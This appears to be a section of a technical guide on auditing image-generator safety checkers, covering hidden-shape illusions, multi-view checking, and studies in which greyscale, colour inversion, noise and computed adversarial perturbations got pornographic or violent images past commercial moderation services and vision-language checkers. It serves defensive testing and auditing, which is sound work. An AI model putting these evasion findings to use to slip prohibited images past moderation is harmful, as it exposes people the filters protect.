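Shrinking an image can also help a model recognise hidden content. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 112 illusions with hidden words or objects. At full size, no model recognised more than 5.4% of either kind. Shrinking the images raised recognition to at least 91% for every model, with the best results at 32 to 128 pixels. Changing brightness or contrast at full size mostly failed, so shrinking probably helped by removing fine detail.

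A later test was much less encouraging. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 harmless illusions with hidden outlines or words and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly published vision-language model, to name what was hidden. The table gives the share it recognised after different kinds of preparation.

| Preparation | Outlines | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| Shrinking to 40 pixels | 19.4% | 53.6% |
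| Original plus three blurred versions | 33.3% | 63.4% |
| Seven versions, most common answer | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Network trained to recover the shape | 60.2% | 61.6% |

Li and colleagues avoided settings that made shapes too faint for people to notice, while Liu and colleagues included fainter shapes. This may explain part of the difference, but even at the strongest setting in the later test, shrinking recovered only 37.4% of outlines.

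The trained network added only 7.4 milliseconds per image, but it learned from one type of generator's images and did not always transfer to others. With one other set-up, outlines were recognized 4.8% of the time using the network, compared with 22.6% for the blurred versions. An operator using this method should train the network on its own generator's images.

Recall alone can overstate how well these methods work. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) added harmless digit illusions to the test and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of permitted images that pass. Simple filters reached at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained system that used only the original image reached 79.5%, and one that learned how to weight seven versions of the image reached 93.2%.

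That system still wrongly flagged 9.4% of the digit illusions. An operator should measure the false-positive rate on ordinary pictures before adding a blurred version to every check.

A hosted service can also check any second image a user supplies to guide the generator. The message hidden in the output is plainly visible in that image, and GPT-4o flagged all 62 such images in Qu and colleagues' test.

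### Checking tiles, panels and regions

Checking an image at several scales helps catch both small details, which need a closer view, and hidden shapes, which need a coarser one. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (2026) tested eight vision-language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, on pictures built from text characters, and found that they stopped recognising the large shape formed by the characters above a certain image size. An operator can check the whole image, add a small or blurred copy to catch large shapes, and use the following methods for details.

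The program cuts the image into overlapping square tiles and checks each one. Without the overlap, a tile boundary could split the prohibited detail.

**Example – nine tiles**

An operator cuts a 1,024-pixel square image into three rows of three overlapping tiles, each 512 pixels square and starting 256 pixels from the last. Any region up to 256 pixels wide and high lies completely inside at least one tile. When the checker shrinks a tile to 224 pixels, a 100-pixel region is 44 pixels wide, compared with 22 if it shrinks the whole image. Each tile also covers only a quarter of the image, which reduces dilution by the rest of the scene.

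Smaller tiles preserve more detail, but more of them are needed to cover an image. Tiles 224 pixels wide need no shrinking, but covering the same image with half-overlapping tiles of that size takes 81. Zhang and colleagues designed a set of square patches at several scales that covers objects of every size. The number of patches grows with the square of the image's side length.

The checker can use the highest score from any tile, since averaging would bring back the dilution that tiling is meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network to merge the patch embeddings into one, which is convenient for searching a large collection. This convenience matters little for a checker, and with separate scores a reviewer can also see where to look.

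**Panel splitting.** For comics and grids, the program can look for straight borders and check each panel as a separate image. A panel from a 3 × 3 grid then fills the checker's whole input instead of 75 pixels of its width. If the borders are missing or irregular, the program can check overlapping tiles instead. A service that arranges generated pictures in a grid should check each picture before joining them and then check the finished page, because panels that are harmless separately can have a prohibited meaning together.

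A **region detector** finds people, faces or objects, and the checker then examines an enlarged crop around each one. This usually takes fewer views than tiling a large image, but it misses anything the detector overlooks. Zhang and colleagues point out that such detectors find only their predefined classes. For example, a detector trained to find people would not crop a small symbol on a wall.

Reading CLIP's patch embeddings directly would avoid running the encoder several times. Chew and colleagues found that averaging them does not work, because CLIP's final layer was trained only on the summary embedding. Kang and colleagues compared each patch with each word of a description and trained a small network to score the results. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 72.4% on a test of object positions but fell from 67.7% to 43.7% on a flower classification test. An operator would need to evaluate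 this approach separately before using it to block images.

### What extra views cost

If the checker blocks an image whenever any view exceeds the threshold, every view is another chance for a false alarm.

**Example – ten views of each image**

If an operator checks the whole image and nine tiles, a permitted image passes only if all ten views pass. With an independent false positive rate of 0.5% per view, the probability of this is 0.995^10, or about 95.1%, so the checker wrongly blocks about 4.9% of permitted images.

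On a service with 990,000 permitted images a day, this would raise the number of wrongly blocked images from 4,950 to about 48,400.

Views of the same picture are not independent. The total false alarm rate would be 0.5% if every view raised false alarms on the same images, and 5% if no two views did. The actual rate depends on this overlap, so the operator has to measure it on ordinary output. If the views were independent, checking 81 small tiles and the whole image would give a rate of about 34%.

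With ten independent views, keeping the total false positive rate at 0.5% would require a rate of only about 0.05% per view. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which would lose some of the recall that the extra views added.

Tiles may also have a higher false positive rate than whole images because they remove context. A close-up of a shoulder can resemble nudity, and a tile from a picture of an operating theatre may show only blood. The operator should choose a separate threshold for each type of view, and could also run a second check when a tile is flagged instead of blocking the image immediately.

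Checking ten views separately takes roughly ten times as much computation as checking one. This may be affordable with a small classifier, but at GPT-4V's price in the UnsafeBench test, checking ten views each of a million images would have cost $200,000. An operator could save money by using extra views only for images with several panels, many people or a score just below the threshold. The score rule would miss heavily diluted images, which may score far below the threshold, so the operator should also run the full check on a random sample.

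### Testing size, position and layout

An auditor can do much of this testing with harmless content. For a CLIP checker that compares images with stored concepts, the auditor can temporarily add "dog" as a concept:

1. Collect scenes without dogs and record their scores. Choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate.
2. Place a dog in each scene at several sizes, from about half the picture's width down to a twentieth. Repeat this at the centre and near each edge.
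3. Keep the dog the same size and add one, four and nine unrelated objects.
4. Put the dog in one panel of a 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grid.
5. Run the checker with and without the extra views, and report recall and false positive rate for each condition.

The results show where the checker starts to miss small or crowded content, but a prohibited category may behave differently from "dog". The auditor should therefore repeat the hardest conditions with labelled images from the operator's own test set. The first test for hidden shapes can use digits and ordinary words. It should also include scenes with no hidden shape, to measure how often blurring or shrinking causes a false alarm.

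## Simple image changes against commercial moderation services

Blurring or shrinking a picture can reveal a hidden shape, but similar edits can also make a checker miss content it would otherwise catch. Users of a social network or forum can make these edits deliberately, because they control every pixel of the uploaded file that the platform checks. Researchers first attacked commercial moderation services in this setting, several years before image generators became popular.

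### Early tests on cloud services

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, used Google's demonstration website to test pictures with added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum. They raised the noise in steps of 5 percentage points until every label Google returned was wrong. For 100 ordinary photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. For 40 portraits, Google stopped detecting faces at an average of 23.8% noise.

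The researchers warned that noise could get inappropriate images past a content filter, but they tested only object labels, faces and printed text, not Google's ratings for adult or violent content. As a partial remedy, they ran a noise filter over the altered pictures first, and Google then returned mostly the same results as for the originals. An operator that relies on this has to anticipate the kind of alteration, since a filter that removes stray dots won't correct a change of colour.

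A more targeted method than adding random noise is to use a classifier's answers to find small changes that make it choose a particular wrong label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, using an openly available classifier of everyday objects. When they could see all its scores, they succeeded with 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, they succeeded with 93.6% and needed 49,624 queries. With only the top label, they succeeded with 90% and needed 2.7 million.

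Hiding a service's scores therefore makes this attack much harder, though not impossible. Ilyas and colleagues also made Google's general labelling service classify a picture of skiers as a dog, but they did not attack a moderation service.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested moderation services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 pornographic images, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians, whose pictures some platforms restrict. The services missed many of these images even without any alteration. Recall on pornography ranged from 54% for Microsoft to 95% for Baidu, and Google flagged only 30 of the 100 violent images.

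The researchers then altered the images that each service had flagged. They report a success rate of about 100% for simple edits such as noise, greyscale and brightness changes. This rate overstates the danger, because they kept increasing the noise and brightness until the service changed its answer, and some of the resulting pictures were badly degraded. Google's figure for violence is also based on only 30 images. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) reports a more general test, in which simple changes fooled the image classifiers of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai nearly every time, but Amazon's only about half the time.

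### Altered advertisements on social media

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) documents the use of such edits outside the laboratory, which none of these experiments did. The researchers found 4,353 altered pornographic advertisements among about 4.04 million images posted in 2018 on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Most of the advertisements promoted sexual products such as videos and apps.

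Their search tool relied on two features an advertiser cannot remove. An advertisement needs contact details, so the tool looked for text or a QR code. It also has to stay attractive to customers, so the tool cropped the image around each person and checked the crops separately. On 500 hand-labelled images, half of them altered advertisements, the tool had 91% precision and 85% recall.

Noise was the most common alteration, present in 48.9% of the advertisements. Advertisers had covered part of the picture in 34.8%, rotated it in 24.9%, blurred it in 19.0% and changed its colours in only 3.7%. Many combined several methods.

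Yuan and colleagues ran detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai on the advertisements. Each caught between 28.5% and 39.7%, and 35.6% of the advertisements passed all four. These detection rates are lower than the rates for altered advertisements in general, because the researchers left out every altered advertisement that all four detectors caught.

The researchers also searched for images with changes too small to notice, like those Ilyas and colleagues had computed, but found none. To check that their tool could detect such images, they made 200, and it caught 196. The advertisers had apparently used ordinary editing effects, which took little effort and worked well enough. An auditor of an upload platform should therefore test simple edits before optimised ones.

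### Three services in July 2026

Moderation services have changed a lot since then. OpenAI's is based on GPT-4o, a general model for text and images, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested whether newer services were harder to fool by sending about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's service, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch.

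The tests used seven image changes, none of which requires any knowledge of the moderation service. Three are fixed: converting the image to greyscale, inverting its colours, and swapping its red, green and blue channels. The other four vary in strength: two types of blur, Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

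The comparison of all three services used 1,000 images from LSPD, a large collection made for detecting pornography, and followed these steps:

1. The researchers sent each unaltered image to the service and recorded whether it was flagged.
2. They set aside the images that the service had passed.
3. They altered the flagged images and sent them again.
4. They counted a success whenever a flagged image now passed.

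Strong noise can destroy a picture, so they also limited the strength of adjustable changes. They measured each changed image's similarity to the original with MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and gives 1 when they are identical. For each image, they chose the strongest version that stayed above a minimum similarity. The table shows the attack success rates, with the noise limited to a similarity of at least 0.6.

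| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Removing or swapping colours had little effect, so none of the services seems to depend heavily on natural skin colour. Inverting the colours, which also swaps light and dark, changed nearly half of Amazon Rekognition's decisions. Rekognition may rely more on shading than the other two do, but the study did not test this. The small difference between Google and OpenAI on inverted images could be due to chance.

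The three services return different kinds of answers, so the researchers had to decide what counted as flagged. For Amazon's Rekognition, they counted an image as flagged if it got any moderation label. Rekognition labels swimwear and alcohol as well as explicit content, so an altered image that lost its explicit label but kept one for swimwear still counted. An operator that blocks only images with explicit labels could therefore see more successful attacks than the table suggests. Rekognition also returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the customer chooses another minimum, according to AWS's *detect_moderation_labels*.

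Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing conventional classifiers with services built on general models does not by itself make moderation secure. Their results for OpenAI support this, but Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models for the results to show which approach is more robust.

### Results by dataset and category

The researchers ran the wider tests only on OpenAI's service, which is free. They added the sexual, violent and self-harm images from UnsafeBench, along with the Hateful Memes collection. The table shows how often each fixed change made a flagged image pass.

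| Change | LSPD | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Channels swapped | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Colours inverted | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

The same edit was several times more effective on UnsafeBench than on LSPD. LSPD contains mostly obvious pornography, which probably scores far above the threshold, while UnsafeBench has many borderline images that a small change can push below the threshold. An attack success rate measured on very explicit images may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a service that handles more varied content.

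The Hateful Memes figures don't measure how well OpenAI's service recognises hateful memes, because the service does not check images for hate. Alecci and colleagues present the figures as evidence about content whose meaning depends on both words and pictures, but the service must have flagged these memes for something other than hate, such as violence. It flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605. When an altered meme passed, the service had stopped detecting violence, sexual content or self-harm.

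Within UnsafeBench, averaged over all the image changes, decisions about self-harm were the least stable, followed by those about sexual content. Decisions about violence were the most stable at most similarity limits. This ranking fits the finding by Giakoumoglou and colleagues that OpenAI's service gave most self-harm images scores below 0.5. If the few self-harm images it flags score only slightly above the threshold, even weak noise could reverse many of those decisions. A lower threshold might then improve stability as well as recall.

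### Stability and accuracy

Like robust accuracy, these attack success rates exclude images that a service missed before they were changed. They measure stability, meaning how often a decision stays the same after a change that should not affect it, rather than recall.

The LSPD results show why an operator needs both figures.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
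| Flagged when unaltered | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Still flagged after inversion | 539 | 923 | 838 |
| Attack success rate | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |

OpenAI's service lost 74 images to inversion, but an attacker could have uploaded another 88 without changing them at all.

**Example – a stable checker that catches little**

Two checkers each receive 1,000 prohibited images. Checker A flags 950 of them and changes its decision on 190 after a mild blur, so the attack success rate is 20%. Checker B flags 300 and changes its decision on 15, a rate of 5%. Checker B's attack success rate is a quarter of checker A's, but it catches only 285 of the blurred images, while checker A catches 760.

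Alecci and colleagues separated the two measures so that wrong labels and differences between the providers' policies would not count as successful edits. The drawback is that some of the flagged images may have been false alarms, in which case the edit corrected a mistake.

The method also tests only whether prohibited images get past the checker. Noise or inverted colours may make a checker block permitted images too, and an operator has to measure that separately before lowering a threshold in response to these attacks.

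### When the change spoils the picture

Attackers usually want to use an image after it evades the checker, so they gain little if the edit makes it useless.

In the last part of the 2026 study, the researchers removed the similarity limit and made each adjustable change stronger until OpenAI's service passed the image. Gaussian noise worked on every flagged LSPD image, salt-and-pepper noise on 99.56%, and the two blurs on 86% and 89%. With the similarity limit of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise had worked on only 30.37%. Much of the difference probably comes from images so heavily altered that a moderator might reasonably pass them too.

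Many images changed at lower strengths, however. For both kinds of noise, the median strength needed was about 40% of the maximum tested. This figure is hard to interpret without seeing the pictures, because the researchers chose the maximum.

A similarity score is also an imperfect substitute for asking people. MS-SSIM measures structural similarity, not whether the prohibited part of the picture is still visible. Two altered versions of an image could both score 0.6 even if one has noise spread evenly across it and the other has lost the detail that made the image prohibited. An auditor should show a sample of the successful images to human labellers and report how many still break the policy.

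How much image damage an attacker will accept depends on the attacker's purpose. The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo accepted visible noise because customers could still see what was on offer. Someone who wants to humiliate a particular person may accept even a poor greyscale copy if the face is recognisable, but a user who wants a polished picture for private viewing probably won't. Inverting the colours does no lasting damage, because a viewer can restore the original exactly by inverting them again. Platforms that accept uploads can also check an inverted copy, though checking any second version of an image adds computation and false alarms.

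### From uploads to generated images

Someone who uploads a file can add noise or invert the colours first, but an image generator's user cannot, because the program sends the finished pixels straight from the decoder to the output checker. The user can edit the picture after delivery, but the generator's checker has already made its decision by then, so the edit matters only if the user uploads the picture to another platform. Alecci and colleagues draw the same distinction and describe their study as a test of moderation after an image exists.

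The 44% for inverted images at Amazon is therefore not an estimate of how many prohibited images would get past Rekognition in a generator. The result on unaltered images matters more for that, and it depends heavily on the kind of image. OpenAI's service flagged 91.2% of the unaltered LSPD images, but only 30.4% of the generated sexual images in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The two tests used different content and flagging rules, but the gap between these rates is much larger than the effect of any fixed edit on LSPD. Generator operators should address misses on unaltered images first.

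Similar changes can still reach an output checker in a few ways:

- **The prompt.** A user can ask for a grainy, blurred or black-and-white photograph, and the generator will draw the effect as part of the picture. The result differs from noise added to finished pixels, so the operator should test it with generated images, as for paintings and sketches.
- **Uploaded source images.** Many services let users edit their own photographs, and the output may keep the noise or colours of the upload. The operator should check both the upload and the result.
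- **The operator's own software.** Compression, resizing or a watermark added before the check may alter the score. If the service applies them afterwards, the user receives a picture that differs from the one the checker saw.
- **Editing tools inside the service.** If users can apply filters to a generated picture and then post it in a public gallery, the gallery is an upload platform, and the operator should check the edited version before publishing it.

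A checker that reverses its decision after a little noise is added to an image may also miss prohibited images that nobody has edited. A generator makes slightly different pictures each time it runs the same prompt, and the checker may pass some of them. None of the studies described here measured this, but an operator can do so by generating several pictures from one prompt, having people label the prohibited ones, and comparing the checker's decisions on those.

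### A test to repeat after every change

Providers retrain their checkers, and an update that improves average accuracy may still make a checker miss images it used to catch. A user could then get one of those images through without altering it. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) mentions an earlier finding by the same researchers that providers of vision services did not adequately tell developers how those services changed over time.

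Providers also update their moderation models, which may change the results customers get. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI told customers that thresholds set for one model should work very similarly with later ones, but its current guide warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the model. Amazon gave customers who used version 6.1 of its moderation model for video until 13 May 2024 before moving them automatically to version 7, unless they requested an extension of about four weeks.

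Published accuracy figures won't reveal such problems either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results from September 2024 for text but not for images.

Operators can find these changes with a regression test, which they repeat after each update to see whether anything has got worse. Part of it can use metamorphic testing, a software engineering method in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then checks that the answer stays the same. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) tested five commercial moderation products this way, with 21 kinds of change based on a study of 5,000 real image messages. The altered images, which contained offensive text, easily got past the products.

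For an image generator, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose labelled prohibited and permitted images for each category, mostly from the service's own generator. Leave out anything that is illegal to hold.
2. Make altered copies with changes that the service could meet, such as compression, resizing, greyscale, mild blur and mild noise. An upload platform should add rotation and inverted colours.
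3. Ask people to confirm that each copy still deserves the same label, and remove those that don't. Save the files so that every later test uses exactly the same ones.
4. Send the unaltered images twice. Any differences between the two sets of answers show how much the checker varies by itself.
5. Send the altered copies. Record every score and decision, the date, the threshold and the model version.
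6. For each category, report recall and the false positive rate on the unaltered images. Then report how many blocked prohibited images passed after each change, and how many permitted images became blocked.
7. Compare the decisions with those from the previous test, image by image.

The last step can reveal a problem that the totals hide.

**Example – an update that looks harmless**

In a hypothetical test, a checker blocks 900 of 1,000 prohibited images before an update and 905 afterwards, so its recall rises from 90% to 90.5%. The new version catches 45 images that the old one missed, but it also lets through 40 that the old one blocked. If 30 of those 40 show self-harm, and the test contains only 100 self-harm images, recall in that category may have fallen by as much as 30 percentage points.

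The operator should decide before the test how large a drop it will accept in each category. If the new version fails, the operator can adjust its thresholds, add a second checker or send the affected category to human reviewers until the problem is fixed. Some providers let customers stay on an older version. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model name that customers can request instead of the name that always points to the latest version. Amazon includes the model's version number in each response, so a program can raise an alert when the number changes.

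An operator should run the test after any change to the generator, the checker, the thresholds or the code that prepares images, and also on a regular schedule in case a provider changes something without notice. Testing 1,000 images, with six altered copies of each and a second run of the originals, takes 8,000 queries. At the prices Li, Ji and colleagues listed in 2019, those queries would cost $8 at Amazon and $12 at Google. Labelling the images takes far more work than running the queries, but the operator can reuse the labels until its policy or generator changes.

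## Optimised changes to pixels and latents

Someone who can work out how each pixel affects a checker's score can compute a change for one particular image, often too faint for a person to notice. Greyscale, blur and colour inversion, by contrast, are applied the same way whatever the image or checker. Output checkers have had some of their worst results in tests of these computed changes, called adversarial perturbations, with accuracy close to zero. But those tests give the attacker far more control than a hosted image generator normally does.

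### How small changes add up

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets further from the correct one. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L is the loss, θ the classifier's parameters, x the original image, y its correct label and δ the change. The limit ε applies to each colour value separately, so no part of the picture can change much.

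The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Changing an input by ε changes the score by ε times that input's weight. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

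**Example – 150,528 small changes**

A 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel gives a checker 150,528 inputs. Suppose the checker is linear, its weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and each input can change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can then shift by up to 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image is prohibited, lowering it by 1.5 reduces a probability of 80% to 47%. A checker that blocks at 50% would then pass the image. An image that started at 95% would fall to 81%, so the checker would still block it.

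Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half of its changes push the score up and half push it down. If all the weights in the example had the same absolute value, raising or lowering each input by 0.01 at random would typically shift the score by about 0.004, nearly 400 times less than the computed change. A checker that withstands random noise may therefore still be easy to fool with a computed change.

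Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this linear explanation and tested it on handwritten digits. Their linear classifier confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time, but 99% of the time after they changed each pixel by up to 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable to people. Neural networks they trained on images with random noise misclassified between 86% and 90% of the altered digits, about the same proportion as a network trained without noise (89.4%).

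A perturbation counts as an evasion only if the image is still prohibited afterwards. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) models this by treating the true rule as a second linear classifier. In this model, an adversarial example exists if the image lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. A clearly prohibited image that scores just above the checker's threshold meets this condition.

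### Does the linear explanation hold for real checkers?

Modern checkers are deep neural networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. In place of the weights, an attacker uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each input.

Later measurements contradict part of that argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were not linear along the path between an ordinary image and its adversarial version, and were less linear there than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples, so linearity cannot be the whole cause.

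A competing explanation is that classifiers learn from "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that small changes to the image can alter. As evidence, the 2020 paper cites a finding that researchers can train a working classifier on adversarial examples alone. If that explanation is right, a nudity detector may rely partly on faint patterns that people don't notice, and an attacker can change those patterns without changing the nudity.

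The linear sum still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Operators cannot use it to predict how large a perturbation a particular checker will withstand, so they have to measure that.

### What the attacker controls

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. For an image generator, those capabilities depend on where in the process the attacker can make changes.

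| Attacker controls | What the checker receives | Available on a hosted generator? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pixels | The attacker's altered image | No, unless users can edit images before a check |
| Reference image | A new picture based partly on the altered image | Only if the service accepts images |
| Latent | The picture decoded from the altered latent | Normally no |
| Prompt alone | A picture generated from the words | Yes |

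A reference image is a picture that the user supplies to guide the generator, such as a photograph to edit. The user can change every pixel before uploading it, but the output checker examines the new picture that the generator produces.

*SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences, states that users in real-world settings cannot manipulate the random choice of latent. Some interfaces might let users choose a seed, the number from which a program generates its starting noise. This would let them repeat a latent or try another, but not set its values individually. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can change the latent freely, but can also switch off the checker.

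NIST places grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, between white-box and black-box attacks. For example, an operator might train a private head on a published CLIP encoder. An attacker who identified the encoder would know how the checker represents images but not its decision boundary.

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box attacks mainly for testing the worst case. A white-box test on finished pixels gives the attacker the most knowledge of the checker and the most control over its input. A checker that fails this test is fragile, but a user who can only type prompts may be unable to exploit the weakness.

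### What decoding does to a change

Park and colleagues give 16,384 as a typical number of values in a latent. A decoded 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, or 48 times as many. Changing one latent value therefore affects many pixels, and an attacker cannot set each pixel independently, as they could in the linear example.

A small change to the latent might move an object or alter a face in the picture. When researchers attack the latent or the reference image, a small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that the final picture shows the same content, and they should have people label it.

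The randomness of generation can also disrupt an attack. Park and colleagues noted that an input that gets past a checker with one latent may fail with another, and they built a defence, SC-Pro, on this. SC-Pro generates several pictures from slightly changed versions of the same request, runs the checker on each, and blocks the request if the checker flags too large a share of them.

SC-Pro was also tested on an image-editing model, with inputs made by MMA-Diffusion, an existing attack that can alter both the prompt and the reference image. The Stable Diffusion checker on its own passed 79.2% of the attacked images. When SC-Pro varied the embedding of the reference image, that share fell to 8.2% with the better of its two ways of choosing variations, but the share of ordinary images that passed also fell, from 97.8% to 86.9%.

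SC-Pro blocked about 13% of ordinary images, compared with about 2% for the checker alone. Few services could accept that rate for every request. In the text-to-image tests, SC-Pro also used 16 versions of each request, although a variant with a one-step generator was about 30 times faster. An operator could instead limit the check to requests that include a reference image. MMA-Diffusion is older than SC-Pro, so these results do not show how well SC-Pro would work against an attack designed to evade it.

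### Resizing and compression

Preparing an image for the checker may weaken a perturbation that an attacker has added to the finished pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side combines about 21 pixels into each new one, so fine changes partly cancel out. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested cropping and rescaling as a defence because they shift a perturbation out of position. It also tested JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail.

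Several experiments show that this protection is incomplete. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the perturbations computed in many steps. Perturbations computed in a single step survived more often, and no type of edit undid every perturbation. Changing brightness or contrast had much less effect.

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression substantially improved a classifier's accuracy on images with the smallest perturbations tested, but did not help enough to be a practical solution when the perturbations were five or ten times as large.

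Heavy compression also damages the image detail that a classifier needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested detectors that judge whether an image came from a generator, not whether it is safe. Light JPEG compression slightly improved their results under attack, but stronger compression cancelled the benefit. Safety checkers may respond differently, so before choosing a compression setting, an operator should measure the checker's recall on unaltered images at each setting.

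These edits to the output can't remove a perturbation from a reference image, because the generator uses that image before the checker runs. The operator would have to resize or compress the upload before generation. An attacker who knows about a fixed preprocessing step can allow for it when computing the perturbation, so the audit should include that step too.

### UnsafeBench's results by attack

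Qu and colleagues tested seven of the eight UnsafeBench classifiers with random noise and three kinds of computed perturbation. They limited all four to a change of 0.01 per colour value, or about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within the limit after each one. DeepFool searches for a small change that reaches the classifier's decision boundary.

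For each classifier, the researchers drew 500 correctly classified images three times and averaged the results. The table shows robust accuracy on generated images.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.999 | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.408 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.999 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.355 |
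| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.451 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.959 | 0.648 | 0.587 | 0.469 | 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.999 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.324 | 0.634 |

PGD reduced the scores of all five conventional classifiers to 0.003 or less on generated images, and their scores on real-world images were just as low. The two vision-language models did much better. LLaVA still scored 0.587 on generated images and 0.712 on real-world ones, and InstructBLIP scored 0.565 and 0.472 respectively.

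The averages make the conventional classifiers look much stronger than they are, because random noise counts as one of the four attacks.

**Example – NudeNet's average**

NudeNet's average on generated images is (1.000 + 0.076 + 0.003 + 0.082) / 4, or 0.290. Leaving random noise out of the average lowers it to 0.054. An attacker who chose PGD would leave only 3 in 1,000 correct decisions unchanged.

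An audit should therefore report the lowest result across all attacks. A stricter method is to try every attack on each image and count the image as robust only if all of them fail. This can give a lower figure than any column in the table, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

Qu and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the easiest to fool is also based on the averages. But NudeNet's disadvantage comes mainly from its results under FGSM. Under PGD, the classifiers built on CLIP did no better than NudeNet, and under DeepFool the Stable Diffusion checker did slightly worse. CLIP seems to give some protection against a weak attack like FGSM, but none against stronger ones like PGD and DeepFool.

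The correctly classified images included both safe and unsafe ones, so some successful attacks made a classifier block a safe image, and robust accuracy is therefore also not an evasion rate here. The conventional classifiers' robust accuracy under PGD was so close to zero that they must have misclassified images of both kinds. For the vision-language models, an operator would need separate figures for safe and unsafe images to work out the evasion rate.

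### Are vision-language models harder to fool?

The PGD results suggest that they are, but DeepFool reduced LLaVA to 0.458 on real-world images and 0.469 on generated ones. InstructBLIP fell to 0.163 and 0.324. PGD was always the stronger attack on the conventional classifiers. LLaVA's 0.712 under PGD partly reflects the weakness of that attack, since DeepFool left a much lower share of decisions intact within the same limit on the change.

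Vision-language models are also awkward to attack because they answer in sentences. Qu and colleagues steered each model towards an answer of the opposite class, but a perturbation could change the wording without changing the verdict. An attack that targeted the verdict more directly might succeed more often.

LLaVA was also the least stable under weak random noise, which reversed 5.5% of its correct decisions on real-world images but changed almost none of the conventional classifiers' decisions. The researchers could not attack GPT-4V because they had no access to its gradients, so its absence from the table doesn't show that it is robust.

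A perturbation can also make a vision-language checker block a harmless image. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested this on Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's openly published moderation model. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, about three times UnsafeBench's limit, the stronger of two methods made the model flag about 64% of harmless images. The researchers paired these images with realistic requests they had not used to compute the perturbations. If an image-editing service checked uploads with such a model, someone could publish an ordinary-looking photograph that the service would refuse to edit for anyone who downloaded it.

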